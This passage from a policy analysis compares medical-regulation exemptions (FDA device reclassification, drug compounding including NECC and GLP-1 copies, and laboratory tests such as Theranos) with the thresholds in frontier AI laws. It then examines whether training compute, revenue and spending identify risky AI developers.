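Moves to class I also lowered prices. Rogers reports a 32% fall in the price of outpatient procedures that use the devices, or about 27% when the logarithmic estimate is converted to a percentage. The estimate is based on the 15 device types that Rogers could match to insurance claims.

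### Injuries after the moves

Rogers reports in the abstract that severe adverse events didn't increase, but the detailed results for devices moved to class II are less reassuring. The preferred estimate is three additional hospitalisation reports a year for each type of device, on top of a previous rate of one every four years. Estimates using the other two comparison groups are almost the same but have wider margins of error.

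Part of that increase probably reflects greater use, since companies were submitting about four times as many devices to the FDA as before. Rogers could match only three of the 12 types to records of how often doctors used them, too few to calculate injuries per use. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, discussing an earlier version in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, said the adverse-event results for these moves were mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. Those results do not rule out a real loss of safety.

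Moves to class I look better. Rogers estimates that they cut hospitalisation reports by 61 to 71% from the level they would otherwise have reached. The estimated fall of 1.8 reports can't be a drop from earlier levels, because these device types averaged only 0.14 hospitalisation reports a year before the move. Reports for the comparison types must have climbed steeply while reports for the relaxed types climbed much less or not at all. The result therefore depends heavily on how good the comparison types are. It holds across all three comparison groups, though its size varies, and Rogers found a similar pattern after dividing reports by the number of procedures for the 15 types with insurance data.

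### The role of lawsuits

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to liability. In the 1990s, the maker of a class II device could often defend itself in court by showing that it had met the FDA's requirements. Moving a device to class I freed its maker from FDA review but also removed that defence, which left the company more exposed to lawsuits from injured patients. Moves from class III to class II left the defence in place, so Rogers's theory predicts little change in safety from them.

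The theory also predicts that large companies will improve more, because a firm can't pay more in damages than it owns. After devices moved to class I, the probability of a safety-related patent more than doubled at larger listed companies. It rose less at smaller ones, where serious adverse events also fell less. The share of injury claims against small firms that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. A later group of devices, for which the FDA relaxed its rules in 2015, provides another test because their makers had no legal defence to lose. Rogers found no detectable change in the safety of these devices.

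Lighter review therefore brought in small companies while relying on a safeguard that works least well for them. Rogers suggests requiring companies below an asset threshold to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to check their products. This threshold would work in the opposite direction from California's, because only small firms would have the extra duty. The requirement would be harder to apply to catastrophic AI risk, because the damage could exceed what any insurer would cover and insurers have no claims history for setting premiums.

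The effect of a move on safety also depends on the age of the device type. Rogers estimates that moves to class II harm safety for types that have been on the market for less than about 30 years and improve it for older ones. For moves to class I, the threshold is about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results. The direction is plausible, since companies and doctors have had time to learn how an old device fails. Developers often replace a frontier model within months, so by this standard it would be a poor candidate for lighter review.

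### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

For new high-risk devices, the evidence favours more testing. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. The EU required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it was effective.

European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe 10 months earlier. But companies had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in the EU, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. The trials had an average of 280 patients for the EU-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones. If nobody in a trial suffered a particular injury, a trial of 280 patients would rule out an injury rate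 above about 1.1%, while one of 1,313 would rule out a rate above about 0.23%.

The additional patients took about nine months to recruit. At the industry's estimate of $1.6 million a month for such a trial, that comes to roughly $14 million, whether the company is large or small.

Grennan and Town examined European hospitals' use of stents while American trials were under way, to find out whether the tr
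results justified the wait. Use of the stents in those trials became steadier and rose on average, while use of other stents did neither. European doctors apparently learned from the American trials but learned practically nothing from using the stents themselves, because nobody systematically linked each stent to its patients' outcomes.

Grennan and Town then used a model of the market to estimate how much testing would be best. Total benefit was highest with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required, which is statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Europe also benefited from tests it didn't require. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, European welfare from stents would have fallen by 6.4%.

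A lenient regulator can borrow evidence in this way only when the same product is tested elsewhere. If a small AI developer trains its own model and no law requires anyone to test it, there may be no results to borrow.

The study provides little evidence about safety rules as such, because both regions had the same safety standard. It measures the value of learning whether a stent works. It also gives some support to the FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before generative AI devices are sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. If doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, welfare would have been 15 to 18% higher. The European experience suggests that this kind of learning doesn't happen unless somebody organises it.

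### Recalls of devices cleared by similarity

Critics of the 510(k) route often point to recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, describes a study of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Devices with 510(k) clearance accounted for 80 of them, or 71%.

That share should be compared with the number of devices that take the route. According to government figures in the same review, from 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 510(k) notices for class I and II devices and approved 78% of 217 original premarket applications. Clearances therefore made up almost 99% of the total, with about 11,900 clearances and 170 approvals. The years don't exactly match those of the recalls, and the count leaves out changes to approved devices, but 510(k) devices clearly had fewer serious recalls than their numbers would suggest.

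Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in a sample of 28,556 devices in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*. Although 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the rate of recall over time of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recall.

Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and doctors may use some of them more often, so comparing the two routes can't show that strict review makes devices dangerous. It also can't show what would have happened if the same device had taken the other route. Rogers's method comes closer to showing this, because it follows the same types of device before and after a change in regulation.

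Thirteen of the 80 serious recalls are more relevant because they involved class III devices that had gone through 510(k), although the law was meant to put them through the stricter process. Clinical trials might have caught their faults earlier, but according to the review, a small trial could have missed them too.

### Recalls by listed and private companies

Lighter rules for small firms would be harder to defend if those firms' products were less safe. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly traded and private makers of 950 AI-enabled devices. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times.

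Listed companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. They had about 33 recalls for every 100 devices, compared with about three for private companies. After adjusting for clinical evidence, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues estimate that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device as for a private company's, with an uncertainty range of 2.4 to 14.6. They suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early.

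Not all listed companies are large, so this result doesn't show that small makers are safer. Among the recalled devices in the study, 97% of those from smaller listed companies had no reported clinical validation, compared with 78% of those from established listed companies and 40% of those from private ones. These percentages cover only recalled devices, so they don't show how often each group tests its products in general.

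A bigger problem is that the number of recalls depends on sales as well as hazard. Suppose a large company sells 10,000 units of a device that fails dangerously once in 5,000 units, and a small company sells 200 units of one that fails once in 500. The small company's device is ten times as dangerous to each patient, but the large company has an 86% chance of at least one failure, compared with 33% for the small one. If the small company's customers report only half of the failures, its chance of hearing about one falls to 18%. Counting recalls would make the small company's device look safer.

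Recall counts also depend on managers and inspectors. In The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, a recall researcher explains that companies issue nearly all medical recalls voluntarily, which gives managers a lot of discretion. The researcher also reports that FDA inspectors become complacent as they get to know a factory and its staff. A company with many recalls may be better at finding faults, or more willing to admit them.

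Recall rates also differ by type of product. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found that companies had recalled 12% of those that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. If listed companies make more of the scanners and private startups more of the software, part of the apparent effect of being listed would be due to hardware. Ren and colleagues didn't include the maker's size in their analysis, so their results can't show whether this is the case.

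Recalls are linked more consistently to testing than to company type. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Lee and colleagues found that a lack of clinical validation was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after allowing for whether the company was publicly listed. Differences between the products could also explain some of this, but the pattern still gives a legislature more reason to ask whether a product has been tested than how big its maker is.

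*Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, an older study of device makers from 2002 to 2005, finds that recalls were more likely at research-focused firms with broad product ranges and less likely at firms that had been through recalls before. Young companies could be at a disadvantage because they have had few chances to learn from their mistakes. The study also finds no significant stock-market penalty for recalls overall, so investors may give companies little reason to avoid recalls.

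Rogers found that small makers' safety improved less when review was lifted, which is the closest these studies come to direct evidence that small makers are less safe. The finding covers only listed companies, because Rogers had no asset figures for private ones. None of these studies measured injuries per patient for small and large makers of the same product, so the question remains open.

### Selected products and rare disasters

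The FDA chose to relax the rules for devices it thought were safe enough. For many of the moves to class I, it used a cutoff based on past adverse events. Rogers therefore limits the conclusions to lower-risk devices within each class. A regulator that moved devices at random, or moved every device made by a small company, could get much worse results.

Average injury rates are also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose each of the 56 device types that moved to class I had a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year. Over 20 years, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no disaster. If the move had doubled the risk, that chance would still be about one in nine. A doubling of the kind of risk that frontier AI laws are meant to reduce might therefore not show up in Rogers's data.

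Rogers, like Grennan and Town, compares rules that apply to a product regardless of who makes it, and Thomas and Stern look at how such rules affect firms of different sizes. None of them studies a safety rule that binds large makers of a product and exempts small ones. The FDA's tracing exemption for small pharmacies would let researchers compare exempt and covered firms if somebody counted the counterfeit medicines that reached patients through exempt pharmacies and through larger ones.

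## Harm and mass production under medical exemptions

Three American exemptions from medical regulation were based on the assumption that a pharmacy or laboratory would make small amounts for particular patients. Companies used them to supply between several thousand and about a million people. None of the exemptions depended on a company's size.

### The New England Compounding Center

In compounding, a pharmacy prepares a medicine itself, usually for a patient who can't take the approved version. For example, a child may need a liquid instead of a tablet, or a patient may be allergic to a dye. Nobody could run a clinical trial for every such mixture, so federal law exempts compounded medicines from FDA approval if they meet certain conditions, chiefly a prescription for an identified patient. Pharmacies that meet the conditions are also exempt from federal manufacturing standards (FDA,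 *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need*, 2026). State boards license the pharmacies and conduct most inspections.

The New England Compounding Center (NECC) in Framingham, Massachusetts, was licensed as a pharmacy but made injections in large batches and shipped them to clinics across the country, often without real prescriptions. Federal prosecutors later showed that some orders listed celebrities and fictional characters as patients.

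In 2012 NECC sold three contaminated batches of a steroid that doctors injected for back and joint pain. Nearly 14,000 people received injections from those batches. A year later, CDC (2013) counted 751 cases of fungal meningitis and other infections, and 64 deaths. CDC later raised the case count to 753, including a patient who developed meningitis 26 months after the injection. Prosecutors eventually put the deaths at more than 100.

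Tracing the patients probably saved lives. Of the patients diagnosed by October 4, 2012, 28% died within 60 days, compared with 5% of those diagnosed later. But the sickest patients may have come forward first, which would explain part of the gap.

Regulators had known about NECC for ten years before the outbreak. The FDA inspected it in 2002, after reports of patients with symptoms like those of meningitis, but in 2003 it let Massachusetts take the lead. The state settled its case in 2006 and let NECC keep its licence. That December, the FDA sent the company a warning letter, almost two years after the inspection that prompted it. The FDA did not inspect NECC again before the outbreak.

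Two federal courts had disagreed about whether the pharmacy exemption was still valid, so the FDA had to apply different rules in different parts of the country, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO report lends support to drive to regulate drug compounding by FDA* (2013). That gave the FDA some excuse, but selling drugs in bulk without prescriptions also broke Massachusetts rules, and the state could have closed NECC without waiting for the courts.

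### Voluntary registration

Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act. The act restored a single national rule for pharmacies and created a second category, the outsourcing facility, for companies that compound drugs in bulk for hospitals and clinics (Congressional Research Service, *Drug Compounding*).

| | Pharmacy | Outsourcing facility | Conventional manufacturer |
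|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of each drug | No | No | Yes |
| Federal manufacturing standards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to report adverse events to the FDA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prescription for a named patient | Yes | No | Not before it ships the drug |

Registration is voluntary because the act was a compromise. An earlier Senate bill would have imposed a stricter category on any facility that compounded sterile drugs without prescriptions and shipped them across state lines. House Republicans argued that the FDA already had enough power to stop NECC and hadn't used it. The final act instead lets companies sell in bulk if they register and accept federal standards and inspections. Companies that don't register must have a prescription for each patient or seek full approval.

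Supporters of this approach expected hospitals to insist on registered suppliers. Hospitals largely did, as the title of HHS OIG's *Most Hospitals Obtain Compounded Drugs From Outsourcing Facilities* indicates. But a company that secretly makes drugs in bulk under a pharmacy licence, as NECC did, has no reason to register.

Few companies have registered as outsourcing facilities. There were 65 in November 2016, when California, Texas and Florida alone reported 2,533 pharmacies that compounded sterile drugs, according to Lachman Consultants' *Pharmacy Compounding Hits the News Again* (2016). The FDA expects 87 in fiscal 2027, including eight small businesses that pay a reduced fee, according to Lachman Consultants.

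Most of these pharmacies may only fill individual prescriptions, so the figures don't show that thousands are avoiding registration. State regulators can't easily tell whether a pharmacy does more than that. When GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed the regulators, it found some data on the number of compounders but none on the volume of drugs they made.

The FDA has concentrated on the companies that did register. It inspected compounders more than 300 times between May 2012 and April 2016, and 75 of those inspections were at registered facilities, according to RAPS's *GAO Report Highlights Ongoing Challenges*. Even if the FDA had made all of the remaining 225 or so inspections in those three states, it would have covered fewer than one in ten of their sterile pharmacies.

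### Compounded weight-loss drugs

The same law allows more compounding when an approved drug runs short. An outsourcing facility can then make its own version from the raw ingredient, and a pharmacy can make copies regularly or in "inordinate amounts", which is otherwise illegal. A changed version doesn't count as a copy if the prescriber decides the change makes a significant difference for a particular patient.

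Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) are diabetes and weight-loss drugs, often called GLP-1s. The FDA put both on its shortage list in 2022. It removed tirzepatide in 2024 and semaglutide in 2025, according to *FDA Proposal Would Leave Semaglutide, Tirzepatide, and Liraglutide Off 503B Bulks List*. By then telehealth companies had built large businesses selling compounded versions, and Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, estimated in 2025 that about a million Americans were taking them.

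A trade association of outsourcing facilities sued to keep both drugs on the list, but in 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused to block either removal. Many sellers carried on by adding a vitamin or changing the dose and calling the result personalised.

The compounding exemption relies on a doctor's judgement about an individual patient. Semuels (2026), in *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?*, describes a 72-year-old patient whose own doctor declined to prescribe a GLP-1 because of the side effects. A telehealth site arranged a prescription after a brief questionnaire, and a pharmacy sent compounded tirzepatide.

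The evidence of harm is much less clear than for NECC. By the end of July 2025 the FDA had received 605 reports of adverse events with compounded semaglutide and 545 with compounded tirzepatide. A report doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem, and pharmacies don't have to report, so the number of problems the drugs caused could be lower or much higher.

Inspectors found that one pharmacy had sold tirzepatide that failed sterility tests and semaglutide whose strength didn't match the label, according to FDA's *Boothwyn Pharmacy LLC* (2026). FDA's *ProRx LLC* (2026) describes a registered facility that recalled both drugs in October 2025 because it couldn't assure their sterility. Inspectors had more federal standards to enforce at ProRx, but the company still fell short of them.

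### The FDA's crackdown since 2025

The FDA stayed largely quiet until September 2025, while makers of the weight-loss drugs sued compounders with mixed results, according to *FDA puts compounded weight loss drug advertising in its crosshairs*. The agency then sent more than 55 warning letters to online sellers. Pharmacy Times' *FDA and Novo Nordisk Warned of GLP-1 Telehealth Compounding Takedown. What’s Next?* (2026) says the effort felt like "compliance theater" at the time.

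The agency went further in 2026:

- In February it sent 30 more letters. They followed an attempt by the telehealth company Hims & Hers to sell a compounded version of the Wegovy pill, as Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports. The company had planned to charge $49 a month but withdrew the pill under pressure from regulators and Novo Nordisk, according to Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies*. Novo Nordisk also sued, and the two have since resolved their dispute, according to Pharmacally's *FDA Acts to Restrict Compounding of Popular GLP-1 Therapies from Bulk Substances*.
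- In April it proposed to keep semaglutide, tirzepatide and a related drug, liraglutide, off the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use when there is no shortage. It took comments until the end of June.
- In June it sent another 25 letters. Some of the sellers had advertised drugs from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026), although the FDA doesn't approve pharmacies.
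- In September it accused Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston, of making copies in "inordinate amounts", as CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports.

In its letter to Empower, the FDA questioned the claim that the drugs are personalised. According to 康 (2026), in *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視*, the agency found the same justification repeated across many prescriptions. It said that adding vitamin B12 or a similar ingredient doesn't by itself make a significant difference, and that the volume Empower shipped suggested the claimed differences were a pretext. It also objected to telehealth menus that steer doctors towards preset choices. The letter isn't a court ruling. Patients have separately filed a class action over Empower's marketing, according to Richards (2026), in *Empower Pharmacy sold untested GLP-1 weight-loss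 drugs as proven and personalized*.

The FDA had warned Empower at least three times before. In FDA's *Empower Clinic Services, LLC* (2017), the agency objected that some of the pharmacy's drugs didn't meet the conditions of the exemption. FDA's *Empower Clinic Services, LLC dba Empower Pharmacy* (2021) went to the company's registered outsourcing facility. FDA's *Empower Clinic Services, LLC dba Empower Pharmacy* (2025) followed an inspection that found serious deficiencies in production. The company was still operating on a large scale nine years after the first letter.

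The April proposal would not apply to most compounders. Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *FDA moves to exclude three GLP-1s from 503B compounding* points out that it covers only outsourcing facilities, so ordinary pharmacies could continue under the rule on individual need. Outsourcing facilities, which accepted closer supervision, would therefore face the clearest ban.

The government has also loosened the rules for six unapproved peptides. In October 2026 the health department announced that it wouldn't act against pharmacies and doctors that compound them if they meet certain conditions, according to RAPS's *HHS will permit compounding of six peptides ahead of formal rulemaking*. The department didn't say how long this would last, according to NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026).

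### The compounders' case

Supporters of compounding say that it widens access, lowers prices and helps patients who need a version of a drug made for them (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*). The patient Semuels describes paid $250 a month instead of the manufacturer's $399, saving almost $1,800 a year. Patients who can't afford the approved drug may go without treatment, which also has risks.

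The medical argument is that the approved doses don't suit everyone. Outsourcing facilities told the FDA that 5 to 15% of people respond unusually strongly to semaglutide and need less of it, and that many older people have trouble swallowing tablets. The FDA replied that the study cited for the first claim doesn't mention such patients. It added that low-dose pens are on sale, that doctors can raise the dose more slowly under the label, and that people who can't swallow a tablet can use an injection.

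The FDA doesn't consider cost when deciding whether there is a clinical need for compounding. That fits the purpose of the exemption, but it doesn't help patients who can't afford the approved drug. Compounders can charge less partly because they didn't pay for the trials that showed the drugs work. If they could copy any expensive drug indefinitely, companies would have less reason to run such trials. The argument for allowing compounding to improve access was much stronger during the shortage, when some patients couldn't get the approved drug at any price.

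### Laboratory-developed tests and Theranos

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. After Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, the agency maintained that these tests were devices but generally didn't enforce the device rules against them. Most were simple tests that hospital laboratories ran in small numbers for local patients. Laboratories had to follow a separate federal law, CLIA, under which inspectors check staff, equipment and accuracy. CLIA doesn't require anyone to review a new test before a laboratory uses it on patients.

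Laboratories later began to accept samples from across the country and to advertise their tests. Theranos, a California startup, claimed that its machines could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and from 2013 it offered tests in Walgreens pharmacies. The company would have needed FDA permission to sell its machines to other laboratories, but because it kept them in its own, it could treat most of the tests as laboratory-developed.

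Many of Theranos's test results were unreliable. Arizona's attorney general found that the company had sold about 1.5 million tests to roughly 176,000 people in the state, and that it later voided or corrected more than 10% of the results. Some patients' blood was tested on conventional machines, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of Theranos's own device. In January 2016 federal inspectors reported that problems at the company's California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. They moved to revoke the laboratory's licence that July. Juries later convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, and the president, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding investors and patients.

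The FDA tried to close the gap with a rule in May 2024. The rule would have applied the device rules to laboratory-developed tests in stages over four years, starting with adverse-event reports and ending with review before sale. Most tests already in use would have been exempt from that review. Two laboratory associations sued, and on March 31, 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal court in Texas, struck the rule down. Jordan held that a laboratory test is a professional service and not a device, and that Congress had chosen CLIA to regulate laboratories. The FDA didn't appeal, and it withdrew the rule that September.

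Laboratories defend the exemption on practical grounds as well as legal ones. The FDA itself estimated that the rule would cost well over $1 billion a year, and a hospital might drop a test for a rare disease if it had to pay for a full review. Early in 2020, when the government's coronavirus test was faulty, the need for FDA authorisation delayed laboratories that had working alternatives. Laboratories also point out that inspectors stopped Theranos under CLIA, without the FDA needing any new power.

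The evidence on quality is mixed. In a 2018 study in *JAMA Oncology*, laboratories testing for three cancer genes were more than 97% accurate whether they used their own tests or FDA-approved ones. But when the FDA examined 125 early requests from laboratories to authorise coronavirus tests, it found problems with design or validation in 82. The cancer tests were well established, while laboratories had developed the coronavirus tests in a hurry. An exemption that is safe for familiar tests may therefore be less safe for new ones.

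### Size, volume, legal category and enforcement

| Case | What the exemption assumed | What companies did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NECC | A medicine for one patient | Made batches for thousands | A stricter category that companies can choose to join |
| Weight-loss drugs | A temporary shortage or an unusual need | Supplied about a million people, and kept selling after the shortages | Warning letters and a proposal limited to outsourcing facilities |
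| Theranos | A simple test for local patients | Sold tests through a pharmacy chain | A 2024 rule that a court struck down |

The size of the firm explains little. NECC was a private company with one main site, while Hims & Hers is a listed company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Revenue can also be a misleading measure of size. Investors valued Theranos at about $9 billion in 2014, when its revenue was little more than $100,000, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A law that exempted laboratories with low revenue would have treated it as one of the smallest in the country.

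The harm spread as far as it did because NECC produced so much. But conventional manufacturers produce far more, usually without such disasters, so high volume is dangerous mainly when safeguards don't increase with it.

The legal category let that happen because an exemption that depends on having a pharmacy licence, or on where a laboratory uses its test, doesn't limit the number of patients. The custom device exemption, by contrast, is capped at five units a year. JD Supra's *A “New Era” of Consumer Medicine?* asks whether the two compounding categories are enough for the FDA to end mass compounding, and doubts that Congress will change them soon.

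Weak enforcement was the main failure at NECC, because the company was breaking the conditions of its exemption and regulators had evidence of it. With the weight-loss drugs, both the law and its enforcement were at fault, since companies could legally supply huge numbers of patients during the shortages and regulators were slow to act once the shortages ended. At Theranos, fraud made matters worse, but a review before sale would at least have required the company to show data on its tests.

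### What the three cases can and cannot show

Each case shows how an exemption led to harm or created a risk of it. A legislature that copies the exemption can check whether its own law would allow the same thing to happen. It can't tell from these cases how often exemptions fail, because investigators chose the cases for their scale or notoriety.

Even a complete list of disasters would leave their frequency very uncertain. If exactly one outbreak as bad as NECC's had occurred in 20 years, and such outbreaks occur independently, the long-run average could plausibly be anything from one every three or four years to one every 800 years. Estimating the risk to each patient also requires knowing how many doses pharmacies supplied. The 753 infections would amount to 7.5 per million doses if pharmacies had supplied 100 million sterile doses over the period, but 0.75 per million if they had supplied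 a billion.

### An exempt AI developer whose model spreads

The closest AI parallel is a lightly regulated developer whose model spreads widely after release. Suppose developer C, with $10 million in annual revenue, lets anyone download its model, and other companies offer it to 50 million people. C's revenue and training compute stay the same, so it remains in SB 53's basic tier and never has to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

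Better enforcement wouldn't help with C, because C would be obeying the law. In that respect it resembles the compounders during the shortages more than it does NECC. A legislature would have to make the exemption depend on how far the model spreads, just as the custom device rule depends on the number of units. The European Commission can already consider a model's reach when it decides whether to impose heavier duties. A voluntary category like the one for outsourcing facilities would be weaker, unless large customers refused to use models from developers that hadn't joined.

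A limit on the number of users would also have to apply earlier than a limit on medicines. Health officials could trace the clinics that had bought NECC's steroid and warn their patients, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. C would therefore need to test its model before release if it expected to exceed the limit. Even then, the limit would do nothing about a catastrophe that a single user could cause.

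## Measurements of how well compute, revenue and spending identify risky AI developers

Training compute, revenue and spending identify the biggest AI companies fairly well, but none reliably identifies dangerous models. The newest evidence counts most against compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than the American threshold for a frontier model, and some of those models set performance records.

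### Frontier models below the threshold

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's account of his post, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

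*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter, reports that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts later training, so the total is roughly comparable to the legal threshold. Outsiders have had to guess which models exceed the threshold. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 operations, while the larger Fable and Mythos models may well have used more.

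Some of Anthropic's legal duties in California attach to the model and others to the developer. A Claude model below 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases one or cover it in its safety framework. But Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has ever trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold. Because its revenue is far above $500 million, it must then keep a framework and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, even if every later model is smaller.

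A rival that had never trained a larger model would have none of these duties. Developer D, from the earlier examples, has $2 billion in revenue and trained its largest model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and no American frontier law covers it. Kaplan's statement suggests that cases like D's matter in practice, because a company in that position could be selling some of the best models in the world.

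These figures come from one company, which may train more efficiently than others. If Nesov is right about Fable and Mythos, the threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models. It misses the tier just below them, which may be nearly as capable and reach more users.

### Too many models and too few

The more usual complaint about the 10^26 threshold has been that it would soon cover too much. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. That is growth of almost 90% a year.

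The true count may rise more slowly than projected, because such projections depend on public estimates of compute, and Kaplan wrote that these have typically been too high for Claude models. Still, the projection and Kaplan's statement can both be right. Training runs can get bigger across the industry while better methods let some developers reach the frontier with smaller runs.

Whether 200 models would be too many depends on what the law is for. Suppose that 10^26 operations, with today's methods, are just enough to build a model that could help someone make a weapon. A developer in 2030 that uses more than 10^26 operations, with methods at least as good, will also have such a model. All 200 models would then deserve attention, and the threshold would fail only by missing efficient developers who use less compute. But if 10^26 operations turn out not to be enough to build anything dangerous,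 or if society has learned to defend itself by then, the developers of most of the 200 models would be writing reports for no benefit. The regulator would need to lower the threshold in the first case and raise it in the second, but the FRONTIER Act would only let it raise the threshold.

### How fast a fixed threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it needs

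10^26 / 6^*t*

The table shows the result for that rate and for a slower and a faster one.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in one year | Compute needed in two years | Time until it falls below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

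Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At the sixfold annual rate, the chips needed to reach the same capability would cost about $12 million after one year and $2 million after two, even if chip prices did not fall. Many startups could afford that. To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to cut the threshold by five sixths every year.

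The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, which is not guaranteed. It also assumes that the developer knows the new methods, although leading companies keep many of theirs secret, and that savings found in very large runs also apply to small ones. The sixfold figure is based on performance across a broad set of benchmarks, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or slower.

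Other estimates suggest that methods matter more than scale. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute and data. On that estimate, a compute threshold would measure the smaller part. Nesov gives an example based on two guesses, that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods that arrived in 2026 made training three times as efficient. If both are right, a rival using those methods could match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies only above 10^26, so the rival could avoid being covered.

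This also weakens one of the main advantages of compute as a measure, which is that outsiders can check it. backslashN argues that Kaplan's statement is a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because a dangerous project might fit on a group too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities turn out to need.

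### Distillation and thinking time

A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. If developer A uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to teach a small one, and training the small one takes 5 × 10^24, the small model's training compute is a twentieth of the American threshold. A would still be a frontier developer because of the large model. If another company distilled the large model through A's paid service, the law might cover neither the small model nor its maker. New York's original act included distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment removed them, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

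The center also lists pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. These should matter less in California because both modify an existing model, and the original training run probably still counts toward the compute total.

A model's performance can also depend on how much compute it uses when it answers. In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which it had trained to reason at length before replying. The longer such a model reasons, the better it does on many tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although the bill's threshold almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. A few months later, the equally small o3-mini matched the full o1 in those subjects. Dozens of small models can also work together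 on one task, and a threshold applied to each model separately would exempt the whole group.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests into one score. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which American laws count as training compute. The laws don't count the time a model spends on each answer, which a user can increase after the developer has filed its report.

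Even the compute that does count is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute spent on generating artificial training data, on runs that failed and had to restart, or on learning that continues after release. If D spent 3 × 10^25 operations generating data for its model of 8 × 10^25, the combined total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and D would become a large frontier developer in a state that counted the operations spent on data but remain unregulated in one that didn't.

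### Prediction error as a substitute for compute

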